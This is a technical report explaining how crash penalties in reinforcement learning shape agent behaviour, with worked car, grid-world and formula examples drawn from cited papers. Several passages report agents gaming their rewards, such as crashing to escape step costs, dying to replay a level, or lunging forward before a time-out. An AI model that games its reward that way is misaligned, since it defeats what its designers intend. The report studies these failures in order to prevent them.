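# Crash penalties in reinforcement learning: how large negative rewards make agents avoid catastrophes, and when they fail

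## How a penalty on crashes makes an agent cautious

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. Researchers use this method to train simulated characters, walking robots and game-playing programs. Many of these tasks have an outcome that the designer wants the agent to avoid almost regardless of how well the rest goes, such as a robot falling, a car hitting a wall, or the pressure in a chemical plant rising high enough to cause an explosion. Researchers call such outcomes catastrophes, failures or error states. In this report, "crash" means any of these outcomes, whether or not anything collides.

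An agent of this kind is guided only by its rewards and has no separate instruction not to crash. Designers therefore usually attach a large negative reward, called a crash penalty, to crashing and rely on the agent's pursuit of total reward to make it avoid crashes.

### Rewards, returns and values

At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (for a car, its position and speed), chooses an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which the agent receives no further reward.

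The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 10, the same reward one step later as 9, and two steps later as 8.1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. It is an expectation because chance may affect what happens next.

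The value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. When chance affects what happens next, the value is the average of this sum over the possible outcomes.

A crash penalty of size K gives the agent a one-off reward of −K when it enters a crash state. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe this as the seemingly straightforward way to handle error states and say that an optimal policy will then avoid those states "in general". Avoidance is not guaranteed, because the objective contains only total reward. Losing 100 points by hitting a wall counts the same as losing 100 points by driving slowly, and enough reward elsewhere can make up for the crash.

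The agent also receives the penalty only when the car hits the wall, which is too late to avoid the crash. The penalty can change behaviour only if its effect reaches earlier states, where the agent still has a choice. The rule for values passes the effect back to those states.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at one cell of road per step. It needs three cells to stop, so once it is three cells or fewer from the wall, it will crash whatever the agent does. Let K = 100 and γ = 0.9. The agent earns +1 for each cell it chooses to drive while it can still stop, and after that it receives only the penalty.

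One step before the crash, the next reward is −100 and nothing follows it, so the state's value is −100. Two steps before, the next reward is 0 and the next state has a value of −100, so its value is 0.9 × (−100) = −90. Three steps before, the value is 0.9 × (−90) = −81. The car is still undamaged in all three states, and their values are low only because they lead to the crash.

With four cells to go, braking brings the car to rest, with a value of 0. Driving on earns 1 but leads to a state worth −81, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × (−81) = −71.9, so the best policy for this reward function is to brake. With five cells to go, the best policy is to drive on, because that earns 1 and still leaves time to stop. The agent therefore brakes only in the last state where braking works, which leaves no safety margin.

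*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this to deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The paper distinguishes states where failure can still be avoided forever from doomed states, where the system has not failed yet but inevitably will. For example, a robot that has gone over the edge of a shelf is doomed even though it is still intact. The paper proves that, if there is an upper limit on how long a doomed system can take to fail, some finite penalty makes the best controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. Increasing the penalty further lowers the values of doomed states but leaves the other values unchanged, since a controller that never fails never incurs the penalty. The necessary size can be calculated, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) starts from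 the same requirement, that every action leading to an unsafe state must have a lower value than the safe actions. For the car, any K above about 1.4 would be enough.

That simple result depends on reliable brakes. Suppose they slip one time in ten, and each time they do, the car rolls one cell forward and the agent has to choose again.

| Cells to the wall | Reliable brakes: brake | Reliable brakes: drive on | Slipping brakes: brake | Slipping brakes: drive on |
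|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | **1.90** | −0.06 | **0.41** |
| 5 | 0 | **1.00** | **−0.66** | −5.56 |
| 4 | **0** | −71.9 | **−7.29** | −71.9 |

Each figure is the value of an action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and bold marks the better action. With four cells to go, braking now fails one time in ten and leads to a doomed state, so even the better action is worth −7.29. With five cells to go, driving on would earn 1 but lead to that state worth −7.29. The reward for the extra cell no longer makes up for the risk, so the best policy brakes one cell earlier than before. The agent keeps this margin without being told to, because the chance of brake failure also lowers the value of earlier states, from which the car usually escapes.

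This margin doesn't eliminate crashes, though. A car that starts braking at five cells crashes if its brakes slip twice in a row, which happens once in a hundred approaches. The agent could start at six or seven cells and crash far less often, but at K = 100 the reward for one more cell outweighs the remaining risk. With K = 1,000, the best policy starts braking at six cells and crashes once in a thousand approaches. These probabilities are easy to calculate in a toy problem, but in a realistic one the designer knows the penalty and not the crash probability that results from it. Geibel and Wysotzki consider this a drawback of the method.

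### Forgone reward

An agent can have reason to avoid a crash even when the crash penalty K is zero. If a crash ends the episode, the agent loses the reward it would otherwise have earned, called the forgone reward.

The standard example is pole-balancing, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it upright. In the version described in *Cart Pole*, from the Gymnasium library of test environments, the agent earns +1 on every step, including the one on which the pole falls, and there is no penalty for failure. The episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and otherwise stops after 500 steps.

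If we ignore the 500-step limit and set γ = 0.99, balancing forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent receives nothing after a fall, so it loses up to 100 in discounted reward by falling.

A reward of +1 per step, discounted by 0.99, works like an explicit crash penalty. A run that ends with a fall on step T has a return of 100 − 99 × 0.99^(T−1). The 100 is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The rest is exactly what a crash penalty of 99 would contribute in a task with no other rewards. George Washington University's *Addressing Sparse Rewards*, a page of lecture notes, describes an optional setting of the same task that uses such a penalty, with 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the episode ends. With discounting, the two settings rank all policies in the same order. Without discounting, the rankings differ,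 because a fall on step 10 and a fall on step 400 both score −1 in the penalty version, while the +1 version gives a higher return for every extra step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a related result in its own framework, where adding a constant to the reward adds exactly a term for the probability of survival, so a reward of one per step is already an incentive to survive.

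Designers set the size of a crash penalty directly, but the size of the forgone reward depends on the discount factor (at γ = 0.9, the same +1 per step is worth only 10 over an endless run) and on how well the agent is doing. A beginner that would have dropped the pole 20 steps later anyway loses about 18 by dropping it now, while an expert loses the full 100. The deterrent therefore grows as the agent improves and is weakest early in training, when crashes are most common.

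Robotics researchers rely heavily on this mechanism. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, a character that falls gets zero reward for the rest of the episode, which the paper describes as a way to discourage undesirable behaviour. *HuMBLE* (2026), on humanoid robots, adds a constant positive "survival" reward at every step for the same purpose. Termination penalties vary across the test tasks in *SafeExplorer* (2026). A simulated runner called HalfCheetah receives an explicit −1 on the terminal step. The Go1 robot task has an optional termination penalty, but the main experiments set it to zero, so a Go1 that fails loses only its future reward.

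A per-step survival bonus can be too small or too large. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and scored the results without the bonus. The bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, the agent struggled to learn even a basic walking gait, and with too large a bonus, it collected the reward for staying up and neglected the rest of the task. Similarly, in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), policies trained from scratch tend to be too cautious on difficult terrain, halting in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling.

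All of this assumes that future rewards are positive. When each step brings a negative reward, ending the episode prevents further losses. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with a simulated pendulum that can avoid further negative rewards by failing early.

### The best policy and the trained one

The values in the car example are those of the best policy for the reward function. An agent starts training without these values and has to estimate them from experience, so it has to crash to learn that crashes are penalized.

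Suppose the agent driving the car with reliable brakes starts with every estimate at zero. After each step, it replaces the estimate for what it just did with the reward it received plus 0.9 times its current estimate for the next state. The first crash affects only the estimate for the state directly in front of the wall. The second crash lowers the estimate for the state before that to −90, and the third lowers the next one to −81. Only the fourth crash lowers the estimate for driving on with four cells to go, which is the only place where the agent can still avoid crashing. Practical algorithms usually move an estimate only part of the way at each update, which takes more crashes, though some pass a reward back over many steps at once, which takes fewer. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that agents that learn from penalties alone cannot reach zero catastrophes, because they must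 try catastrophic actions to learn that these carry a negative reward. With large penalties, the catastrophe rate should *ideally* fall quickly to zero afterwards.

A crash penalty can therefore fail in two ways. The best policy for the reward function may itself crash, as the car with slipping brakes does once in a hundred approaches. Or the best policy may be safe, but training fails to find it, or finds it and later loses it. A proof about optimal policies covers only the first kind of failure. Massiani and colleagues state that their analysis does not hold when a neural network represents the values, because the network's estimates for safe and doomed states are no longer independent. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

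An agent that has failed to learn to avoid crashes can look the same as one that has learned to crash because crashing gives a higher return. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a robot arm to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy trained without the paper's obstacle-avoidance term ended up with a 100% collision rate. The paper calls this a failure to learn, which may be right. But the reward in its final design also subtracts the distance to the goal and a fixed amount at every step, and its default collision penalty is only 0.2. If the preliminary runs used similar numbers, an early collision would have ended the episode before the agent received a long series of negative rewards, and crashing could have been close to the best available policy.

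If the reward function favours crashing, the designer has to change the rewards, because more training will only make the agent better at crashing. If training missed a better policy, a larger K may not help. One way to tell these cases apart is to write a simple safe controller by hand, run it in the same environment and compare its return with the trained agent's. If the agent crashes but still scores higher than the safe controller, the reward function is the more likely cause. If the safe controller scores higher, training missed a better policy.

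## Choosing the step rewards and how an episode ends

A crash penalty that deters crashes under one set of rewards can fail under another, because a return-maximising agent will crash if that gives it a higher return than avoiding the crash. The designer therefore has to set the rewards for ordinary steps, and decide what happens after a crash, before choosing K.

### When crashing beats waiting

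Designers often charge an agent a small amount for every step to make it hurry. Suppose a car pays a cost c on each step until it reaches its destination, and a fallen tree blocks the only road. The car can wait behind the tree, or it can drive into it, which ends the episode with a reward of −K. If the tree never moves, waiting for ever costs

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Crashing at once costs K and waiting forever costs c/(1 − γ), so crashing is better whenever K is the smaller of the two. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, waiting costs 10, so the best policy hits the tree if K = 5 and waits if K = 20. The distance to the tree doesn't affect the choice, because discounting shrinks the crash penalty and the remaining waiting cost by the same factor. If the car earned 0.1 per step instead of paying it, it would wait even with no crash penalty, because crashing would forfeit the future reward.

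Raising the discount factor increases the total penalty for waiting. At γ = 0.999 the total is 100, so a designer who raises γ to make the agent plan further ahead can leave the crash penalty too small. Without discounting, the total depends on the time limit, and a limit of 1,000 steps also gives 100. In that case, the penalty still to come from waiting shrinks as the episode goes on. With a crash penalty of K = 50, crashing is better while more than 500 steps remain, and waiting is better after that.

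Most obstacles eventually move. If the road has a 2% chance of clearing on each step, the expected discounted sum of the step penalties while waiting is only 0.1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 3.4. A crash penalty of 5 is therefore large enough to prevent crashes in ordinary traffic but not at the fallen tree, so tests in ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal the problem.

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe a self-driving agent on a blocked road that hits a static obstacle because the accumulated penalty for lack of progress outweighs the collision penalty. They credit the example to Knox and colleagues, who audited published driving rewards, and don't test it themselves. They argue that adjusting the weights may help but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the agent receives no safety signal until it collides. Their new reward function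 therefore penalizes the agent on every step that it drives too close to other vehicles and obstacles, with the required distance depending partly on speed.

On an ordinary step, their agent earns up to 1 for progress. It loses up to 1 for risk and 1 for breaking a traffic rule, and smaller amounts for poor driving style and discomfort. When an episode ends, only a final reward counts:

- 50 for reaching the goal, or 25 if the car arrives too far to one side
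- −50 for leaving the road
- between −25 and −50 for a collision, depending on speed

Running out of time carries no penalty, because the researchers didn't want to discourage waiting at intersections.

We can apply the waiting-cost condition to these numbers. A car standing well clear of an obstacle earns nothing for progress and loses 0.125 per step for driving below the desired speed. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty for waiting forever is 12.5, half the smallest collision penalty. Above γ = 0.995, the penalty for waiting forever is larger than the penalty for a slow collision. The paper's list of reward parameters doesn't include γ, so we can't tell from it whether this reward function would prevent the crash in the example.

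The researchers trained agents in simulated intersections without traffic lights and tested them on three intersections not used in training. The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk term. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Density | Collisions, no risk term | Collisions, with risk term | Off-road, no risk term | Off-road, with risk term |
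|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points, which matches the "21%" in the paper's abstract. But off-road failures, which carry a penalty at least as large as the one for collisions, rose by almost 10 points. The two kinds of failure combined therefore fell by about 11 points. That is still a real gain, but it was measured at busy intersections and provides little evidence about permanently blocked roads.

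A third agent, rewarded only for progress and obeying traffic rules, collided in 42.5% to 61.9% of episodes. That reward didn't penalize standing still, so those collisions can't have been a way to escape a penalty for waiting.

### One penalty, five policies

*Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2010), uses a small grid world to show how much the step reward alone can change the best policy. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square below it is an exit with a reward of −1, which represents a crash with K = 1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. There is no discounting.

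| Reward for each step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round, but accept some risk in squares beside −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) draws the policies in the table square by square. In the first, the agent goes along the bottom row and up into the −1 exit, which is only one move nearer to the start than the +1 exit. In the no-risk policy, an agent in the square to the left of the −1 exit walks into the inner wall. It usually stays where it is, but when it slips, it moves up or down and never into the exit. It may hit the wall many times before it gets away, which is acceptable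 because the penalty for each attempt is close to zero.

The crash penalty is 1 in every row, but the best policy ranges from crashing on purpose to accepting any delay to avoid a crash. The last row shows a different failure, in which the agent never crashes but never finishes the task either.

Published values for this grid differ slightly. Hahsler, in *MDP*, subtracts 0.04 for each move except the one that enters an exit, and gets a value of 0.745 for the starting square, where Gao gives 0.705. Leaving out that one penalty adds the same 0.04 to every run that reaches an exit, which explains the difference and leaves the best policy unchanged.

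### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant b to the reward on every step is different, because a longer episode collects it more often. Over an episode of T steps, the addition to the return is

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant b to every step reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because all policies gain the same amount. If the agent can end the episode, a positive b favours policies that keep it going, and a negative b favours those that end it.

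Adding the constant b to every reward penalizes ending the episode, as the +1 per step does in pole-balancing. The penalty is γb/(1 − γ), or 9.9 with b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and it also applies when the agent reaches the goal. Suppose ordinary steps give a reward of 0 and the goal gives 5. After 0.1 is added to every reward, the agent gets 5.1 for reaching the goal on its next step and a discounted total of 10 for driving around forever. To cancel the penalty and keep the best policy unchanged, a designer can add a further γb/(1 − γ) to the reward on the last step of every episode, however it ends.

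*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions, and shows that this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from those rewards, so that they lie between −1 and 0, the agent seeks death. This happens because the reward after death is still 0, even though nobody wrote that value into the reward function.

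According to *Rewards*, a page in the documentation for the simulated driving tasks in highway-env, scaling and shifting rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the developers normalise rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They also forbid negative rewards, because these may encourage an agent to end an episode early by causing a collision. The claim about scaling is correct, provided that the crash penalty is scaled along with everything else. The claim about shifting conflicts with the reason for forbidding negative rewards, since it holds only when the agent can't change the length of the episode, and an agent in these tasks can shorten an episode by crashing.

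Adding a positive constant to every reward can deter crashes far more than the stated penalty does. The usual highway-env reward is a speed term minus a collision term. Suppose each term has a weight of 1 and a collision ends the episode. Driving at minimum speed then earns 0 per step and a collision at that speed earns −1, so crashing lowers the return by 1 compared with driving slowly for ever. Normalising adds 1 to every reward and halves the result, so slow driving earns 0.5 per step and the collision earns 0. At γ = 0.99, driving slowly for ever now has a return of 50. After correcting for the halving, the deterrent is 100 times as large as before, and nearly all of it is the future reward the agent loses by crashing.

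The parking task in highway-env is an exception to the rule against negative rewards. Its reward is the negative of the distance to the target position, minus a penalty for collisions. If a collision ends the episode, an agent that hasn't learned to park can lose less reward by crashing, unless the collision penalty exceeds the total distance penalty it would otherwise accumulate.

Designers can also remove negative step rewards by clipping them at zero. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the documentation for MetaDrive, another driving simulator, describes an option to do this when driving in recorded traffic. The code clips the ordinary driving reward before applying the crash penalty, so the agent is still penalized for crashing but not for waiting. However, the agent can no longer distinguish slightly bad driving from very bad driving, because clipping sets both rewards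 to zero.

### What happens after a crash

So far, a crash has ended the episode. The designer can instead let the agent carry on after a penalty, or return it to an earlier point and let it keep collecting reward. The penalty needed for the car behind the fallen tree, with c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, depends on this choice. The table assumes that −K replaces the ordinary step reward on the step of the crash, that the rest of the journey is worth 5 if the crash clears the road, and that a fresh start is worth 3.

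| After the crash | Value of crashing at once | Crashing beats waiting for ever if |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | −K | K < 10 |
| The car carries on, but the tree still blocks the road | −K − 9.9 | K < 0.1 |
| The car carries on, and the crash has cleared the road | −K + 4.95 | K < 14.95 |
| The car returns to the start and keeps collecting reward | −K + 2.97 | K < 12.97 |

Continuing the episode after a crash removes the incentive to crash just to end it, as long as the crash leaves the agent no better off. If crashing clears the road ahead, the agent may accept the penalty K to get through. It may also accept the penalty to get a reset, like an agent in the video game Road Runner that died in order to replay a level.

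Ordinary training resets don't have this effect. The simulator starts a new episode after each crash, but the new rewards don't count towards the old return. The problem arises if the training code treats the reset as one more step and adds the value of the starting state to the value of crashing.

Ending the episode makes sense when a real crash would disable the system. But it can slow learning, because an agent that crashes early rarely sees the rest of the task. In MetaDrive, a crash ends the episode by default, but in the version for safety research, episodes continue after collisions with vehicles and objects. The developers explain that this version contains extremely dangerous scenes, and that ending episodes too often would make training too hard.

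MetaDrive also records a cost of 1 for a crash, separately from the reward. If the agent is trained on reward alone, the designer has to subtract this cost from the reward for it to have any effect. The designer must also decide whether to penalize the agent once per crash or on every step of contact. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 100 if the agent stays against an obstacle forever.

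### Time limits are not crashes

Most training episodes also end after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a common mistake to treat this limit as a true ending. The right treatment depends on whether the limit is part of the task or only part of the training procedure.

If the time limit exists only for training, the agent should learn as though the episode continued. The learning algorithm counts only the final reward at a true ending, but at a time-out it should also add the discounted value estimate for the next state, as it does on any other step. Without this addition, called bootstrapping, the algorithm sometimes assigns zero value to the future of a robot that is still upright. Its estimates then settle between zero and the true value, so they understate the reward the robot would lose by falling and weaken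 the deterrent.

Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at time-outs, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. They also found that this bootstrapping made learning on a grid task much less sensitive to the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience that some algorithms train on. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements from the same change, especially on two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

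The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a crash. The algorithm then adds the estimated value of the crashed state to −K. Nothing happens after that state, so no later experience corrects the estimate, and a high estimate can cancel the penalty. Simulators therefore need to report crashes and time-outs separately, as MetaDrive does. MetaDrive also has a setting that marks time-outs as true endings, but its developers advise against using it.

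If the task has a real deadline, the agent needs to observe how much time is left, because the best action depends on it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a car in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. On each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With unlimited time and no discounting, staying in the queue always succeeds, and constant overtaking succeeds about 35% of the time. With ten steps left, staying succeeds about 1% of the time and overtaking about 25%. An agent that observed the remaining time learned to adjust its risk accordingly. Agents without that information learned fixed mixtures of the two actions that varied between training runs.

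As a real deadline approaches, a crash also forfeits less future reward, until only K deters it. Hopper, trained on 300-step episodes and able to observe the time remaining, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the episode had continued.

A short time limit can also hide the fact that a crash penalty is too small. If training episodes last 50 steps and the algorithm treats time-outs as endings, waiting behind the fallen tree lowers the return by at most 3.95, so K = 5 looks sufficient. Once the designer corrects the handling of time-outs, waiting lowers the return by 10, and crashing becomes the best policy.

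### Checking the rewards and endings

A designer can check these choices before training:

1. Find the reward for a step on which the agent waits safely and makes no progress. Divide it by 1 − γ, or, if there is no discounting, multiply it by the number of steps allowed. This is the value of waiting.
2. Work out the value of crashing at once, which is −K plus the discounted value of anything that follows. If it exceeds the value of waiting, reduce the step cost or change what follows the crash before raising K.
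3. Compare finishing the task with delaying for ever. If delay scores higher, the step rewards are too generous.
4. List every way an episode can end and look up how the training code treats each one. The value after a crash or a success that ends the episode should be zero. After a time-out, the code should bootstrap, unless the deadline is real and the agent can observe the time left.
5. Write one simple policy that waits and another that crashes as soon as it can. Run both in the environment with an obstacle that never moves, and compare their discounted returns after all normalisation and clipping. If the longest run is too short for later rewards to become negligible, add the value of the remaining wait by hand.
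6. Repeat the comparison after any change to γ, the time limit or the scale of the rewards.

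## Calculating how large the penalty must be

A crash penalty K is large enough when the policy with the highest return is also the safest one available. The threshold penalty is the smallest K above which this holds. It is easiest to calculate for an agent that makes only one choice.

### One risky choice

Suppose a risky option earns V with probability 1 − p and ends in a crash, with a reward of −K, with probability p. A safe option always earns S. The expected return of the risky option is (1 − p)V − pK, so the agent takes the safe option only if

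S > (1 − p)V − pK

which rearranges to

K > ((1 − p)V − S)/p

Take a delivery robot that earns 10 if it cuts across a road and 8 if it uses a footbridge.

| Chance of a crash on the road | K must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 190 |
| 0.1% | 1,990 |
| 0.01% | 19,990 |

For small risks, the required penalty grows as 1/p, so a crash that is ten times rarer needs a penalty about ten times larger. The designer therefore has to base K on the smallest risk the agent should refuse. If the designer assumes a 1% risk and sets K = 200, the robot will still cross any road where the risk is 0.1%.

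The threshold can also be written as (V − S)/p − V. The last term, V, is the reward the robot loses in a crash, whatever K is. At a crash risk of 20%, that loss alone is enough to cancel the road's advantage.

Often both options carry some risk. Let R_A and R_B be their expected returns before the penalty, and let A be the riskier option, so that p_A is greater than p_B. The agent prefers B if

K > (R_A − R_B)/(p_A − p_B)

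Only the difference in risk matters here. If the footbridge were nearly as dangerous as the road, K would have to be very large to make the robot use it.

The car with slipping brakes faces a series of such choices. It earns 1 for each cell it drives before braking, and its brakes slip one time in ten. Working backwards from the wall with γ = 0.9 gives the penalty K at which each extra cell of safety margin becomes worthwhile.

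| Starts braking at | Crashes per approach | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cells | 1 in 100 | 17 |
| 6 cells | 1 in 1,000 | 188 |
| 7 cells | 1 in 10,000 | 2,091 |
| 8 cells | 1 in 100,000 | 23,230 |

Each extra cell reduces the agent's reward by 1 but prevents only a tenth as many crashes as the previous cell. K therefore has to grow about elevenfold with each cell, tenfold because the crashes are rarer and a little more because the penalty comes a step later.

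### When the crash comes later

Discounting weakens a delayed penalty. If the crash comes H steps after the choice that caused it, a penalty of K counts for only γ^H × K at the time of the choice. The agent may also earn reward before the crash.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a penalty that is large enough to cover both effects. Suppose every step reward lies between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action always leads to a crash within H steps. At best, the agent earns r_max on each of those H steps and then pays the penalty, for a return of

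r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − γ^H × K

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid crashing forever. At worst it then earns r_min on every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the best case for the unsafe action is below this, which requires

K > [(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max]/(1 − γ)

The paper uses a smaller constant, (1 − γ)K, because its agent receives the penalty on every step after the crash, not just once. In a task where the episode ends at the crash, this constant would be 100 times too small at γ = 0.99.

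With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these values for K:

| Steps until the crash (H) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 | 105 |
| 500 | 7.6 × 10²³ | 15,100 | 649 |

A penalty much larger than the step rewards can therefore still be far too small if the crash takes a long time to happen. Raising γ reduces the penalty needed in this table, but it can increase it when safe behaviour earns negative rewards, as it did for the car behind the fallen tree. With rewards between −1 and 0 and H = 100, K must exceed about 376,000 at γ = 0.9, 273 at γ = 0.99 and 1,105 at γ = 0.999.

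The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The system is deterministic.
- The agent starts in a state where it can still avoid crashing.
- Once a crash is inevitable, it happens within a known number of steps.
- The step rewards have known limits, and γ is below 1.

The paper counts H from the first state in which a crash is inevitable. The proof needs the count to start at the action that led to that state, so a designer should add one step to H. The extra step makes little difference unless γ is low.

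The formula gives a penalty that is sufficient but usually larger than necessary. For the car with reliable brakes, it gives 3.7, although 1.4 is enough, because it allows for a doomed car that keeps earning 1 on every step. This car earns nothing after the first step.

In the paper's experiments, the training program recalculates the constant from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, with γ = 0.99 and a horizon of ten steps. If a robot could stagger for 50 steps before an inevitable fall, a penalty based on ten steps might be too small. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula requires a penalty of 65 for a horizon of 50 steps, compared with 10.6 for ten.

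### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe if every policy optimal for it avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much as any other policy that does so. Their theorem on finite penalties guarantees this for every penalty K above some threshold, so raising K further does not make the best policy worse. For the car with slipping brakes, however, the best policy changes each time K passes another value in the table.

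The theorem's assumptions are much the same as those of the derivation above. It also applies if the system can continue after a failure, but the penalty then has to offset any reward the agent can collect afterwards. The researchers expect the result to extend to systems with random disturbances, as long as there are states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance.

Their formula is similar to the one above, but it separates the rewards available in doomed states from the values of safe ones. This helps a designer see which rewards make a large penalty necessary. The paper illustrates the point with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using γ = 0.6:

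- If the satellite earns 1 at its target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough. It can reach the target from every state where failure is avoidable, and it earns nothing once failure is inevitable.
- If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right height, whatever its speed, K has to be 111. A satellite passing through at a speed from which it can't recover still collects the reward.
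- If it loses reward for moving fast and for using its thruster, K has to be 136, because some safe states now have low values.

The required penalty also grows exponentially with the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the first doomed state when one leads to another. For example, the designer would penalize a robot for going over the edge of a shelf rather than for hitting the floor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, moving the penalty from 500 steps after the mistake to 10 steps after it reduces the sufficient K from 15,100 to 10.6.

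A larger K doesn't harm the best policy, but the researchers expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. A very large one can cause poor exploration and numerical problems during training. They also acknowledge that designers often can't obtain the quantities in the formula, such as the lowest value of any safe state.

### The Minmax penalty

These results assume that the agent can avoid crashing altogether, but when chance plays a part, even the safest policy may sometimes crash. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formula for that case, called the Minmax penalty. It defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of a crash from every starting state. In the paper's setting, crashes end the episode, rewards are not discounted, and every policy considered is certain to reach a terminal state eventually.

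The formula uses two properties of the environment, its diameter D and its controllability C. D is the longest average episode length over all starting states and policies. C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Two policies are compared at the starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of different policies.

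If R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards, counting the 0 that follows the end of an episode, the penalty is

K = (R_max − R_min) × D/C

or −R_min, if that is larger. This has the same form as the comparison between two risky options. The numerator, (R_max − R_min) × D, is the most that two policies' rewards could differ by before the final penalty, and C is the least that their crash probabilities could differ by.

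The paper's main example is a small task called chain-walk. The agent starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal, and each step earns −1. A parameter p controls how unreliable the actions are, and at p = 0 they always work. In that case, if entering the unsafe state also earns −1, the best policy goes straight there, because the return is −1 instead of −2. The best policy goes to the goal only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2, so K must exceed 2. The formula gives the same result, with rewards ranging from −1 to 0, D = 2 and C = 1.

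The choice between the actions matters less as they become less reliable. At p = 0.4, their chances of ending safely differ by only 0.2, so dividing by C multiplies the required penalty by five. At p = 0.5, the two actions are equally dangerous, so no penalty can make the agent safer.

Calculating D and C directly would require the crash probability and average duration of every policy. In the paper, the agent instead estimates a penalty during training. It tracks the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates so far. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives, in place of the ordinary reward, either the lowest value estimate minus the highest or the lowest reward, whichever is lower. This rule sets C to 1, which is too high when the environment is random. The researchers expect accidental crashes to correct this gradually, because crashes lower the value estimates and so increase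 the penalty.

This feedback has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the agent sometimes enters a state where it is certain to crash on the next step. The value of that state is −K, so if the highest value is 10, the rule raises the penalty to K + 10. The state's value then falls to −(K + 10), and the penalty can rise again on later visits.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested different penalties in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without entering lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. The researchers varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0 and ran 70 training runs of 10,000 episodes. The agent learned policies that often ended in the lava when penalties were small, and took longer to settle on a policy when they were large. The penalty the agent estimated for itself balanced safety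 and learning speed well.

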